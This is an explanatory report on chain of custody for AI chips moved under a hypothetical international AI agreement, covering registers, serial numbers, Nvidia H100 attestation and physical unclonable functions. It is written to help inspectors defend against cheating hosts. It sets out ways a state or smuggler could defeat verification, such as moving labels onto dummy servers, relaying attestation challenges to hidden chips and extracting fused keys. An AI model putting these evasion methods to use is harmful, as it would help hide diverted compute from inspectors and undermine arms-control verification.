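# Chain of custody for AI chips in transit and storage

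## What a chain of custody for AI chips has to prove

A chain of custody is the unbroken, documented control of an item as it moves between holders and places. Police keep one for evidence so that a court can trust that the knife in the exhibit bag is the one they took from the kitchen. Nuclear inspectors use the same idea for fuel and weapons material. More recently, researchers have proposed it for AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models.

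The proposals start from a possible agreement between states to limit AI development. Under it, the state or company that holds the chips (the host) would move them either to a plant that destroys them or to a facility where inspectors acting for the other parties can monitor what they do. The chips would be in transit for hours or days, and the inspectors would need reason to believe that the chips that arrive are the ones that left, that none are missing, and that no one altered or used them on the way. No such treaty exists. Nuclear inspectors have used the methods for decades, but so far their use for chips has only been proposed.

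### The goods

In the trade, "AI chip" refers to an assembly of parts. At its centre is a silicon die, which measures about eight square centimetres in Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model that policy papers now use as a standard unit. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die in the same package and supply it with data. The package and its power electronics share a small circuit board, forming a module that one person can carry in a bag. The H100 module draws up to 700 watts. Eight modules plug into a baseboard, which goes into a server with ordinary processors, network cards, storage and fans. The server weighs around 130 kilograms and draws around 10 kilowatts at full load. Data centres stack several servers in a rack. In some newer designs, the whole rack works as a single machine, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips.

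The modules are expensive for their size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 16 H100s in 2025 at roughly $500,000, or about $31,000 each.

In a hypothetical shipment, a host sends 4,096 H100-class chips to a monitored facility 48 hours away. The chips travel in 512 eight-chip servers, packed one to a crate and 16 crates to a truck, and fill 32 trucks. At the 2025 price, the chips cost about $4 million per truck and about $128 million in total.

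Inspectors can count AI chips one by one, which is an advantage over much nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA 2022) separates material in "item form", meaning individually identifiable units such as fuel assemblies or drums, from material in "bulk form", such as liquids, gases, powders or large numbers of small pellets with no individual identity. Bulk material has to be weighed and chemically analysed, and every measurement has an error. If a receiving plant finds slightly less uranium than the sender declared, the cause may be theft or measurement error, and the IAEA lists hiding a diversion in this shipper-receiver difference as a known method of concealment. Chips are counted rather than measured, so if an inspector finds 4,095 modules where the papers list 4,096, measurement error cannot explain the difference.

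The advantage holds only while each item stays intact. A crate contains a server, which contains eight modules, each with its own memory. Removing a module doesn't change the number of servers, so a check would reveal the loss only if the register lists modules and someone opens the server. The parties to an agreement would have to agree on which unit to count before the first shipment.

### Five claims and their violations

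*Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, includes three tasks in chain of custody: establishing where an item comes from, tracking its movements between facilities and confirming that nobody has altered it. For chips, these tasks break down into four claims about the hardware, and a fifth claim, about the chips' activity, is also needed.

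| Claim | Violation | How it might look in the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are the same items that left | Substitution | A crate arrives with eight dead modules under copied serial numbers |
| All of them arrived | Diversion | 509 crates reach the facility, with papers for 509 |
| Each is complete | Stripping of parts | A server arrives with its casing intact and its network cards gone |
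| None has changed | Tampering | A genuine chip arrives with firmware that misreports its identity or its work |
| None ran on the way | Covert operation | A truck stops for a day at a building with a strong power supply, and the crew plugs the servers in |

A host that diverts chips will usually put something in their place, because a count would otherwise reveal that they were missing. The IAEA describes two ways to do this in the nuclear case: replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another site for the duration of the inspection. Either method would work on a shipment of chips if inspectors only counted the items, so they can rely on the count only if they also establish the identity of each item.

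Stripping warrants a separate claim because the parts are useful on their own. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Network hardware connects servers into a cluster that can train a large model, so the register that Scher and colleagues propose would list the associated interconnects as well as the chips.

Tampering with a chip in transit does most of its damage after the chip arrives. Inspectors at a monitored facility may rely on the chip's own electronics for some of their evidence, such as attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. If the host altered the chip in transit, it would still be altered when it entered the facility, and this evidence could be unreliable. Tampering matters much less for chips on their way to destruction, because shredding destroys them whether or not their firmware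 was altered. For those chips, inspectors care most about identity and completeness.

Someone could covertly run AI chips during transit or storage, a risk with no close counterpart in a shipment of uranium. This matters because an agreement would largely restrict what the chips produce. Someone can take away a trained model as a file and return every chip to its crate, so the shipment may arrive complete, genuine and on time after the violation has already happened.

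### Tags, seals and continuity of knowledge

Nuclear custody relies mainly on tags, seals and surveillance, which people often confuse. NTI defines a tag as any feature, built in or applied, that identifies one particular item. The simplest examples are serial numbers and bar codes. A seal reveals whether someone has opened a container or a room. According to NTI, it must leave a permanent and unambiguous record of the access, but it need not keep anyone out. Surveillance is observation over time, by an inspector on site or by a camera.

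None of them can replace the others. A bar code on a crate identifies the crate but doesn't show what is inside it. An unbroken seal is little assurance if the host has cut through the back of the crate and repaired it. The IAEA therefore treats the container, the means of fastening and the seal as one sealing system, and its inspectors examine all three.

Inspectors use these devices to preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which means that facts verified earlier about an item still hold because nothing could have changed unseen. The IAEA defines containment as the structures, containers or equipment that preserve continuity of knowledge by preventing undetected access to items or undetected movement of them, and surveillance as the collection of information for the same purpose. With continuity of knowledge, inspectors can avoid measuring everything again at each stop.

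Attaining this knowledge and maintaining it are separate steps. According to *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014), a paper listed by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, the agency's conclusions about a state depend on confidence in both. If the host fills a crate with counterfeit chips before the inspectors' first look, and the inspectors miss them, the crate will arrive with every seal intact and still contain counterfeits.

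When continuity fails, there is a custody gap, a period for which nobody can vouch for the item. A gap does not prove cheating. The IAEA notes that an anomaly in seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and that only verifying the material itself finally settles the question. If a seal on stored or shipped chips is broken, a new inspection can re-establish much about their identity, number and completeness, but it is much less likely to show whether the chips ran during the gap.

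### Who has proposed it

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) uses nuclear safeguards as a model. States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors check those declarations on site. In an appendix, he outlines how AI chip accounts could be verified in a similar way. He separately covers attempts to get chips to undeclared locations, the hosting of chips there, and tampering with the design features of chips at known locations.

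According to his review of the nuclear record, the strongest verification systems have had no known major failure, but an earlier system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Chip custody has the same limitation because it begins only when a chip enters the register, so it provides no information about chips the host never declared.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than trying to detect secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites. The supply chain for chips, by contrast, is narrow. They describe locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then keeping them under observation. Whenever a chip moves, a chain of custody has to maintain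 that observation until the chip reaches its next location.

The most detailed text is the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, all four at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research organisation that regards artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the speed of one H100, and a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Every such cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23, and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22.

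These limits show how serious a loss in transit would be. Two crates of the invented shipment hold exactly 16 chips, so a host could assemble a covered cluster by diverting three crates, or 0.6 per cent of the consignment. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate, the 128 chips on a single truck would pass 10^22 in about 22 hours. If someone managed to power and network all 4,096 chips for the full 48 hours, they would perform roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. That is below the threshold for the ban on new training runs but far above the limit for existing models. Running them all would also take about five megawatts, so one truck that goes missing for a day is the more realistic worry.

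The inspectors also could not count on finding a lost truckload afterwards. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They consider the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### What the draft leaves open about transport

Article V of the draft gives each party 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. The register lists location, type, quantity and interconnects, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and each party must update it at least every 90 days. Any later transfer requires 14 days' notice and the approval of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and inspectors must be able to observe the move. For a transfer between countries, the sender and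 receiver coordinate with the inspectorate on routing, custody and receipt. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate arranges for their destruction to be certified. Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, which are monitored from fabrication until installation.

Chips would move often at the start. The largest data centres could stay in place and in private hands, with monitoring added, while owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a larger site. Much of the early traffic would therefore be small lots from many addresses, which are the hardest to find if they go missing.

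The two articles contain little detail about that traffic. The inspectorate "may require" chain-of-custody records, but the draft does not specify their contents. An opportunity to observe could mean riding in the truck or standing at the loading dock. Neither article mentions seals, limits how long a journey can take, or sets out what happens when a truck arrives late or with a crate missing, although Baker's earlier outline does include rules on time in transit. Emergency transfers are a particular weakness. The host may move chips for safety or security reasons and give notice as soon as practicable, after which the inspectorate verifies that the move took place as reported. Without seals or records from the journey, it is hard to see how the inspectorate would do this.

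Under the draft's definitions, chips in the same place count as a cluster even if they are not connected. Read literally, this makes a truck carrying 128 chips a covered cluster outside a declared facility. Approval of the transfer presumably resolves this, but the draft does not say so explicitly.

Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the specifics of inspection separately with the IAEA. This is a reasonable way to draft a treaty, but it means the rules for chips in transit have yet to be written.

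### A host with the resources of a state

Whoever writes the custody rules has to decide what kinds of cheating the rules must withstand. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced state actors will attempt subversion, and chip custody needs the same assumption. The owner is the suspect here, whereas ordinary cargo security assumes that the owner wants the goods to arrive and that the thief is an outsider. A state can print perfect labels, copy a commercial seal and open a chip package in a well-equipped laboratory. It can also have its police close a road, or declare an emergency to justify an unplanned stop.

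The remaining restraint on a host is the risk of being caught. To estimate how long better on-chip controls would take to develop, Scher and colleagues assume that competent states may try to break the controls but face major consequences if caught. Against such a host, tamper-evident equipment is useful because it leaves a detectable trace of interference, even if it cannot stop the interference. A host that no longer minds being caught can keep the trucks and the chips in them. The chain of custody then provides early warning, and the agreement's enforcement provisions govern the response.

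The host also has reason to distrust the inspectors. Baker expects chip users to object that verification could expose sensitive data and software to spies and saboteurs. A server's drives may hold model weights or customer files, and an inspector with free access to 512 open servers could copy them or leave something behind. The host will therefore want limits on what inspectors may open, connect to or carry away, and the five claims have to be provable within those limits.

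## Registering each chip before it moves

A chain of custody can preserve only what inspectors established at the start, so they need a baseline inventory before the host loads the first truck. This inventory lists every item in the shipment, its identifying features and its condition. Inspectors at the receiving end will compare the arriving goods with the list. Its usefulness depends on the unit it counts and on how hard the identifiers are to fake.

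### Racks, servers, modules or dies

Inspectors could register the hardware at four levels. The table applies each level to the invented shipment, assuming the 512 servers stood four to a rack before packing.

| Unit registered | Entries | What a host could remove unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 128 | Whole servers, once the crew has emptied the racks for packing |
| Server | 512 | Modules, network cards and drives inside the closed casing |
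| Module | 4,096 | The chip package, if a workshop solders another onto the registered board; network cards and drives |
| Die | 4,096 | Network cards, drives and other parts outside the package |

A server-level register leaves a large gap because a host could replace one module in each server with a dead one of the same weight. All 512 servers would arrive under the right serial numbers, but the host would keep 512 chips worth about $16 million. That many chips is 32 times the 16-chip threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

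Registering whole racks makes more sense when the rack works as a single machine, as the GB200 NVL72 does, but even then one entry covers 72 chips, and a single missing chip would be hard to spot from outside.

Registering the die solves most of this, because the die does the computing and is the hardest part to replace without leaving a trace. A host could hardly remove the high-bandwidth memory from the package without wrecking the chip, but the network cards could still be removed. A sensible register would therefore be nested. Each crate's entry would list its server, the server's entry would list the module in each of its eight slots, and each module's entry would identify its die. The network cards would have their own entries.

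Recording the extra detail takes more work. If a team needed 15 minutes to open each server, photograph the boards and record the parts, the shipment would take 128 team-hours, or 16 hours for eight teams working in parallel. That is manageable for a cargo worth $128 million, but much less so for hundreds of small owners each handing over a few servers.

### Printed serial numbers and the Supermicro case

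The simplest identifier is a serial number printed on a label. Servers and modules normally carry one already, and an inspector can read it in seconds with the power off. But the number identifies only the label, which can come off the hardware.

A US criminal case involves this weakness. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2026) alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked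 servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required US licences. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, about four times the value of the chips in the invented shipment.

To hide the loss, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly first used the replicas in an August 2025 audit by Supermicro's own compliance team. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, they reused some for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them. The Indian Express, in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, dates the staging to December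 2025 and also reports an allegation that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will be sentenced in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Liaw's trial was originally due in November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives March 2027 as the new date, but this still needs confirmation. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating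 with the investigation.

It is unclear how closely the auditors looked. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer with no stated role in the case who concluded from the indictment that the compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme. If so, the company may well have had an accurate list of the servers it had sold, though only a sticker connected that list to the objects in the warehouse.

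An inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching the servers on and trying to read their serial numbers electronically, which would have failed because the replicas did not work. If most of the stock was fake, checking even a few dozen machines, chosen by the inspector on the day, would very probably have been enough.

### Numbers read through firmware

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A technician can use it to read a serial number or other unique identifier from a working chip without opening the server. This identifier is harder to forge than a label because the forger needs hardware that runs.

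Checking the chip's number against the register is still a weak check against a host with the resources of a state. The number is not secret, and the inspector receives it through a driver, the program that passes messages between the operating system and the chip. The host controls the operating system and the driver, so it could install an older or cheaper chip and alter the driver to report any number on the register.

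Nvidia says its data-centre chips have authenticated their firmware since the Volta V100, three generations before the H100. This makes the software inside the chip harder to alter, but someone who controls the host can still falsify the serial number by changing the driver.

### A private key in the silicon

A chip can prove its identity more convincingly by using a secret that it never reveals. In public-key cryptography, that secret is a private key, a number linked to a second number called the public key. The chip can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce one.

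Each H100 has its own private key. Edgeless Systems explains in *Nvidia Hopper H100* that Nvidia burns the key into fuses on the chip during production, and that Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate for the matching public key. The fuses are tiny circuit elements that the factory sets permanently. A host can remove a label or rewrite a driver, but it cannot move this key to another chip without first extracting it from the silicon.

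Nvidia uses the key for attestation, which it developed for customers who rent chips in data centres whose operators they do not fully trust. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's attestation procedure from Nvidia's documents and patents, and from experiments on the open-source part of the driver. Custody inspectors could adapt this procedure as follows.

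1. The inspector's computer generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. The host could not have predicted the number, so it cannot replay a reply that it recorded earlier.
2. The chip returns a signed report that includes the nonce. The report has 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A hash is a short string that changes if the underlying data change. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
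3. The inspector's computer checks the signature against a chain of five certificates. The chip signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives at start-up, and its fused identity key signs the certificate for that attestation key. Further certificates link the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate. The inspector uses a separately obtained copy of the root certificate, since the host's driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
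4. The computer compares the hashes with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions. If one of them differs, the chip is not in the expected state.
5. The inspector records the chip's public identity key in the register, next to the serial number, the slot and the server.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the reference page for its verification software, lists the results of such a check, including whether the nonce matches, whether the signature and certificates are valid, and whether the firmware measurements agree with the reference values. The software also reports the chip's model, a unique identifier, and whether secure boot and the debugging functions are switched on. An inspector would also want to record the debugging status, because debugging functions can give unusually deep access to a chip.

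Chip custody depends on the final step, which is not part of Nvidia's procedure. A valid reply on its own proves only that some genuine Nvidia chip produced it. If the chip's key has been recorded, inspectors at the receiving end can repeat the challenge and establish that they have the same chip. The register would also expose double counting. If a host moved eight modules from a server that inspectors had already checked into one they had not, the same eight keys would appear twice.

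Attestation also works at the first inspection, when a host could already have counterfeits in place. Nvidia created each chip's identity at the factory, so a valid certificate is evidence of where the chip came from.

The same approach could cover some of the interconnects. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, several of its network devices support attestation, including the ConnectX-7 card, which is common in H100 servers. An inspector could then challenge the cards as well as the chips. For a shipment headed for the shredder, the inspector could skip the firmware comparison and check only the devices' identities.

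### Power, location and copied keys

Attestation needs power, and for the H100 it also needs a compatible processor. Gu and colleagues explain that the chip's confidential-computing mode works only with a processor that can run a protected virtual machine, a software environment that the server's operator cannot read or alter. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* specifies an H100 and an AMD processor with the relevant security feature, and Gu and colleagues name an Intel equivalent. When they wrote in 2025, Nvidia's release for the H100 generation did not support the mode across several chips at once. The newest version of Nvidia's claims list has a field for the links between chips and switches, so this may have changed. An inspectorate would have to test the procedure on eight-chip servers before relying on it.

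All this favours registering the chips while they are still installed in the host's data centre, where power and cooling are available. The inspectors would then have to keep each server in view from when the crew unplugged it until someone sealed the crate. If they lost sight of it for even a few minutes, the host could ship a dummy in place of the registered server.

A valid reply also does not show where the chip is. A host could build a replica that forwards the challenge over a hidden network connection to the real chip in another building and returns the real chip's signature. At the sending site, inspectors can make this difficult by disconnecting the network cables, looking inside the casing and challenging many chips at once. Timing the reply can also set an upper limit on how far away the chip is.

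The method assumes that nobody else has the key. Nvidia's threat model excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip package and probes the connection to its memory. Gu and colleagues report that such attacks are considered highly impractical. Excluding them is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator, but less so for an inspectorate facing a state with its own semiconductor laboratories.

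Even so, opening a package to steal its key may gain the host very little. The host wants to keep a working chip while a fake passes the check in its place. If the attack destroys the chip, the host gets the key but loses the H100 it wanted to keep. It would also have to repeat the attack for every chip, because each has a different key. A method that extracted keys without damage, through a firmware flaw or a leak from the factory, would be much more dangerous. The host could then divert a truckload of 128 chips and replace them with fakes that passed the cryptographic check.

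The firmware comparison would not catch every problem because, as Gu and colleagues note, firmware with a valid Nvidia signature can still have vulnerabilities. Inspectors would have to reject versions with known flaws, and they could do nothing about flaws known only to the host.

### Relying on the maker

Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its identity, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, describe an option in which an Nvidia service also does the entire check and returns a signed result. This is convenient, but the inspector must then rely solely on Nvidia for the result. Intel also warns that its own verification service returns no result if Nvidia's is unavailable, and that a long delay can cause the challenge to expire.

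Outsiders can check only part of the design. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations attribute the attestation report to different processors on the chip. They consider the discrepancy harmless for users because the process looks the same from outside. But if experienced security researchers cannot tell which component signs the report, an inspectorate would have to accept much of the design without verifying it.

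This would be awkward in an agreement between the United States and China, because Chinese inspectors would depend on Nvidia, an American company, to vouch for chips in American data centres. Under pressure from its government, Nvidia could certify false identities, or revoke genuine ones to cast doubt on a Chinese declaration. As a remedy, the maker could give the inspectorate a complete list of public keys when the agreement begins, along with the root certificate and the reference values. Inspectors could then run the checks on their own computers and spot any identity created later for an existing chip. The list could also point to chips that the host had never declared, but only if it was complete.

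Many chips cannot be registered this way. According to Nvidia, the built-in root of trust and attested start-up arrived with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia's claims list also names the previous generation, Ampere, as an architecture its software accepts, but inspectors should not assume that an A100, which is an Ampere chip, offers the same proof. Chips from other makers may have a different scheme or none, so an inspectorate would have to assess each one separately. The draft agreement allows for these differences by requiring unique identifiers only "where available", but a host could exploit them by filling the less protected part of its declaration with fakes.

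Broken chips cause the same problem, because any large fleet will include some dead modules, and a dead module cannot answer a challenge. A dummy with a copied label looks just like one. If 1 per cent of the hypothetical shipment failed to respond, that would be about 41 modules, enough for two covered clusters if the real ones were secretly working elsewhere. Inspectors could crate the unresponsive modules separately and examine them by hand, but recognising them again would require an identifier that works without power, such as a physically unclonable function (PUF) measured from the outside.

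## Physical fingerprints that are hard to copy

Manufacturers give chips identities such as serial numbers and fused keys. Each chip also differs physically from every other, because no factory can make two objects exactly alike. Transistors of the same design switch at slightly different speeds, and two circuit boards from the same production line look different under magnification. Engineers can measure this random variation and use it as a fingerprint. They call the measurement a physically unclonable function (PUF) if it identifies one object and is hard to reproduce in another.

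Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) are attractive for chip custody because they address two problems with registration. An inspector can still photograph the surface of a module that is too broken to sign a challenge. A manufacturer could also burn the same key into two chips, but it can't control the random variation that PUFs rely on.

### Glass beads and silicon

Much of the early work took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Pappu developed an optical version in his doctoral thesis. He and three colleagues published their experiments in 2002. They made blocks of clear epoxy, about a centimetre square, containing about a cent's worth of glass beads. A laser shining through a block produces speckle, an irregular pattern of bright and dark spots that depends on the exact positions of the beads. A camera recorded the pattern and a computer reduced it to 2,400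 bits. Changing the angle of the laser gave a new pattern, so one block could supply a very large number of fingerprints.

Copying a block would require placing its beads in three dimensions to within a fraction of a micrometre. Pappu's thesis introduces the term "fabrication complexity" for the difficulty of cloning a physical object. Damage to a block was also detectable. When the group drilled a hole about half a millimetre wide into one, 46 per cent of the bits changed, nearly as many as if they had swapped the block for another.

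In the same year, Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, applied the idea to ordinary chips. They define a PUF as a physical device that turns a challenge (an input) into a response and has two properties. Anyone holding the device can get a response quickly, but someone who has made a limited number of measurements and no longer has the device can learn almost nothing about its response to a randomly chosen challenge. They call a type of PUF "manufacturer resistant" if even the manufacturer cannot produce two identical PUFs of that type.

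That would reduce an inspectorate's dependence on Nvidia but not eliminate it. Nvidia could not make a second chip with the same variation, but it could measure a chip before selling it and keep a copy of the responses.

### Enrolment, distance and the acceptance threshold

Inspectors use a PUF in two steps. At enrolment, once satisfied that the chip is genuine, an inspector measures it and records the result in the register as a reference. At verification, an inspector measures the chip again and compares the result with the reference.

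The two readings will rarely match exactly, because every measurement contains some noise. Engineers count the positions at which two strings of bits differ, called the Hamming distance, and usually express it as a share of the length. This share should be close to zero for repeated readings of one object and close to 50 per cent for readings of different objects, as for two series of coin tosses. For Pappu's blocks, the distance averaged 25 per cent after routine handling and 50 per cent between unrelated patterns.

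Suppose that each H100 in the invented shipment gave a 256-bit response in which noise flips 5 per cent of the bits. A genuine chip would then differ from its reference by about 13 bits on average, and a random substitute by about 128. The inspectors accept any chip that differs by 64 bits or fewer. If each bit varies independently, the binomial distribution gives the probability of both possible errors:

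- False acceptance of a random substitute: Σ C(256, k) × 0.5^256, for k from 0 to 64, which is about 2.4 × 10^−16.
- False rejection of a genuine chip: Σ C(256, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(256 − k), for k from 65 to 256, which is about 1.0 × 10^−27.

Here C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 256. If the host replaced all 4,096 chips with random substitutes, the expected number of false acceptances would be about 10^−12. If all 4,096 were genuine, the expected number of false rejections would be about 4 × 10^−24. Even if the inspectors compared all of the roughly 8.4 million pairs of chips, the chance of finding two they could confuse would be about two in a billion.

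These figures hold only if the bits are independent. In Pappu's experiment, the 2,400 bits varied only as much as 233 independent bits would. If the bits in the example were equally interdependent, the 256-bit response would be equivalent to about 25 independent bits. With the same 25 per cent threshold, a random substitute would then pass about 0.7 per cent of the time, or about 30 times in 4,096. An inspectorate would have to measure the interdependence on a large sample of the actual chips before it trusted any calculated error rate.

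The calculation also covers only accidental matches. A host that knows a chip's reference response can build a device that returns the right bits, and the binomial distribution can't be used to estimate how hard that would be.

### Memory start-up patterns

Most processors contain static random-access memory (SRAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of cross-connected circuits. When the power returns, the pair settles into a 0 or a 1, and a tiny mismatch between its transistors usually determines which. Most cells settle the same way every time. Across thousands of cells, this produces a pattern that differs from chip to chip. Engineers call this pattern an SRAM physical unclonable function (PUF).

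In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) tested how this pattern holds up over time. They switched 16 small microcontroller boards on and off for two years and collected about 175 million readings. At the start, a chip's readings differed from its reference by 2.49 per cent on average. After two years the average was 2.97 per cent, and the worst board reached 3.25 per cent. Readings from different chips differed from each other by about 46.8 per cent throughout. The researchers work for Intrinsic-ID, which sells this technology, but their set-up is simple enough for others to repeat.

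The between-chip figure is below 50 per cent because the cells were biased, with 62.7 per cent of them starting as 1. Two chips with that bias would differ in 46.8 per cent of their bits (2 × 0.627 × 0.373). Using this figure in the worked example raises the chance of a false acceptance to about 6 × 10^−13, which is still negligible.

Ageing affects the cells because a transistor that is switched on slowly becomes harder to switch on. Holding a cell at its preferred value wears down the transistor that created the preference, so the mismatch shrinks and the cell becomes less predictable. A chip stored in a crate without power should therefore change much less than the boards in this test.

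Temperature affects SRAM PUF readings more than two years of use does. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontroller models, using reference readings taken at 25 °C. In one model, the average noise was 3.87 per cent at 25 °C, 5.29 per cent at 10 °C and 5.35 per cent at 50 °C. In the other, it was 4.24, 6.79 and 7.72 per cent at the same temperatures, and the highest single reading was 11.4 per cent. The noise depends on the difference in temperature between enrolment and verification, so inspectors who register a chip in a warm data centre and check it on a cold loading dock should expect more errors.

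The threshold in the example can absorb this. With 11.4 per cent noise, a genuine chip would fail about four times in 10 billion.

Designers can also reduce the noise by discarding unreliable cells. *Estimation during Design Phases of Suitable SRAM Cells for PUF Applications* (2024), a simulation study, proposes excluding from the response any cell whose start-up value changes within the tested temperature range. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports error rates, after a similar selection, of 1 per cent at 25 °C, 1.33 per cent at 40 to 80 °C, and 1.667 per cent after five hours of continuous running. A circuit built specifically as a PUF can be more reliable. In tests on 10 chips, *A Self-Regulated and Reconfigurable CMOS Physically Unclonable Function Featuring Zero-Overhead Stabilization* (2021) found a between-chip distance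 of 49.98 per cent and a within-chip distance of 0.47 per cent, which fell to 0.049 per cent after stabilisation.

### Turning a noisy pattern into a key

If an inspector can read the raw pattern, they can compare it with the register, but the host can read it too and could program a fake chip to return it. A safer design keeps the pattern inside the chip and derives a private key from it. The chip signs challenges with this key, much as the H100 does with its fused key. It rebuilds the key each time it starts, so it never has to store it.

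A single wrong bit would produce a different key, so the chip needs a way to remove the noise, usually a fuzzy extractor. At enrolment, the extractor produces helper data, which the chip can store openly and later uses to correct a new reading.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a chip has five memory cells that start as 10110, and the secret to be recovered is a single 1, written five times as 11111. The chip marks each position where the two strings differ with a 1, which gives the helper data, 01001. At the next start the third cell flips, giving 10010. Comparing this with the helper data in the same way gives 11011. Four of the five bits are 1, so the chip takes the secret to be 1, correcting the error. Real systems use longer and more efficient codes, and Wang and colleagues cite designs that can correct up to 25 per cent of bits, the same share as the threshold in the worked example.

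Someone who sees the helper data 01001 knows that the cells started as either 10110 or 01001, but not which. But if the cells favour 1, 10110 is the better guess because it has more 1s. Biased memory can therefore leak part of the key, and designers have to correct for the bias.

Error correction must be strong enough to handle the bit errors expected in the conditions where the chip will be checked. Zeinzinger and colleagues enrolled a 128-bit pattern at 25 °C. With a tolerance of five wrong bits, the extractor recovered the pattern at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C. With a tolerance of eight, it worked at all three temperatures, but the helper data grew from 81 to 1,600 kibibytes. That growth comes from the particular method they used, and they expect conventional error-correcting codes to need far less memory.

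### Can inspectors read the pattern on an AI chip?

The boards in these studies are cheap microcontrollers, and results from them may not carry over to an H100. The larger obstacle is reading a processor's memory before it is overwritten, which normally happens soon after the processor starts. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, looked for usable patterns in ordinary computer hardware but found none in the registers or caches of the AMD processor they examined in full. On two AMD machines, some registers held readable scraps of text by the time the operating system started, which suggests that start-up software had already used them.

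Researchers found enough untouched memory to build PUFs on an older Nvidia graphics card, the GTX 295, but none on a newer card. An inspectorate should therefore not count on reading start-up patterns from chips already in use, unless Nvidia can offer access through firmware. Even then, the memory would have to lose power completely before each reading, since a restart alone may leave the old contents in place.

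### Circuit delays

Gassend and colleagues measured how long signals take to travel through a chip. They used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and put the same set of loops on each one. A signal runs continuously around each loop, and a counter records its oscillations over a fixed period. Tiny differences between the transistors and wires make the same loop slightly faster on one chip than on another.

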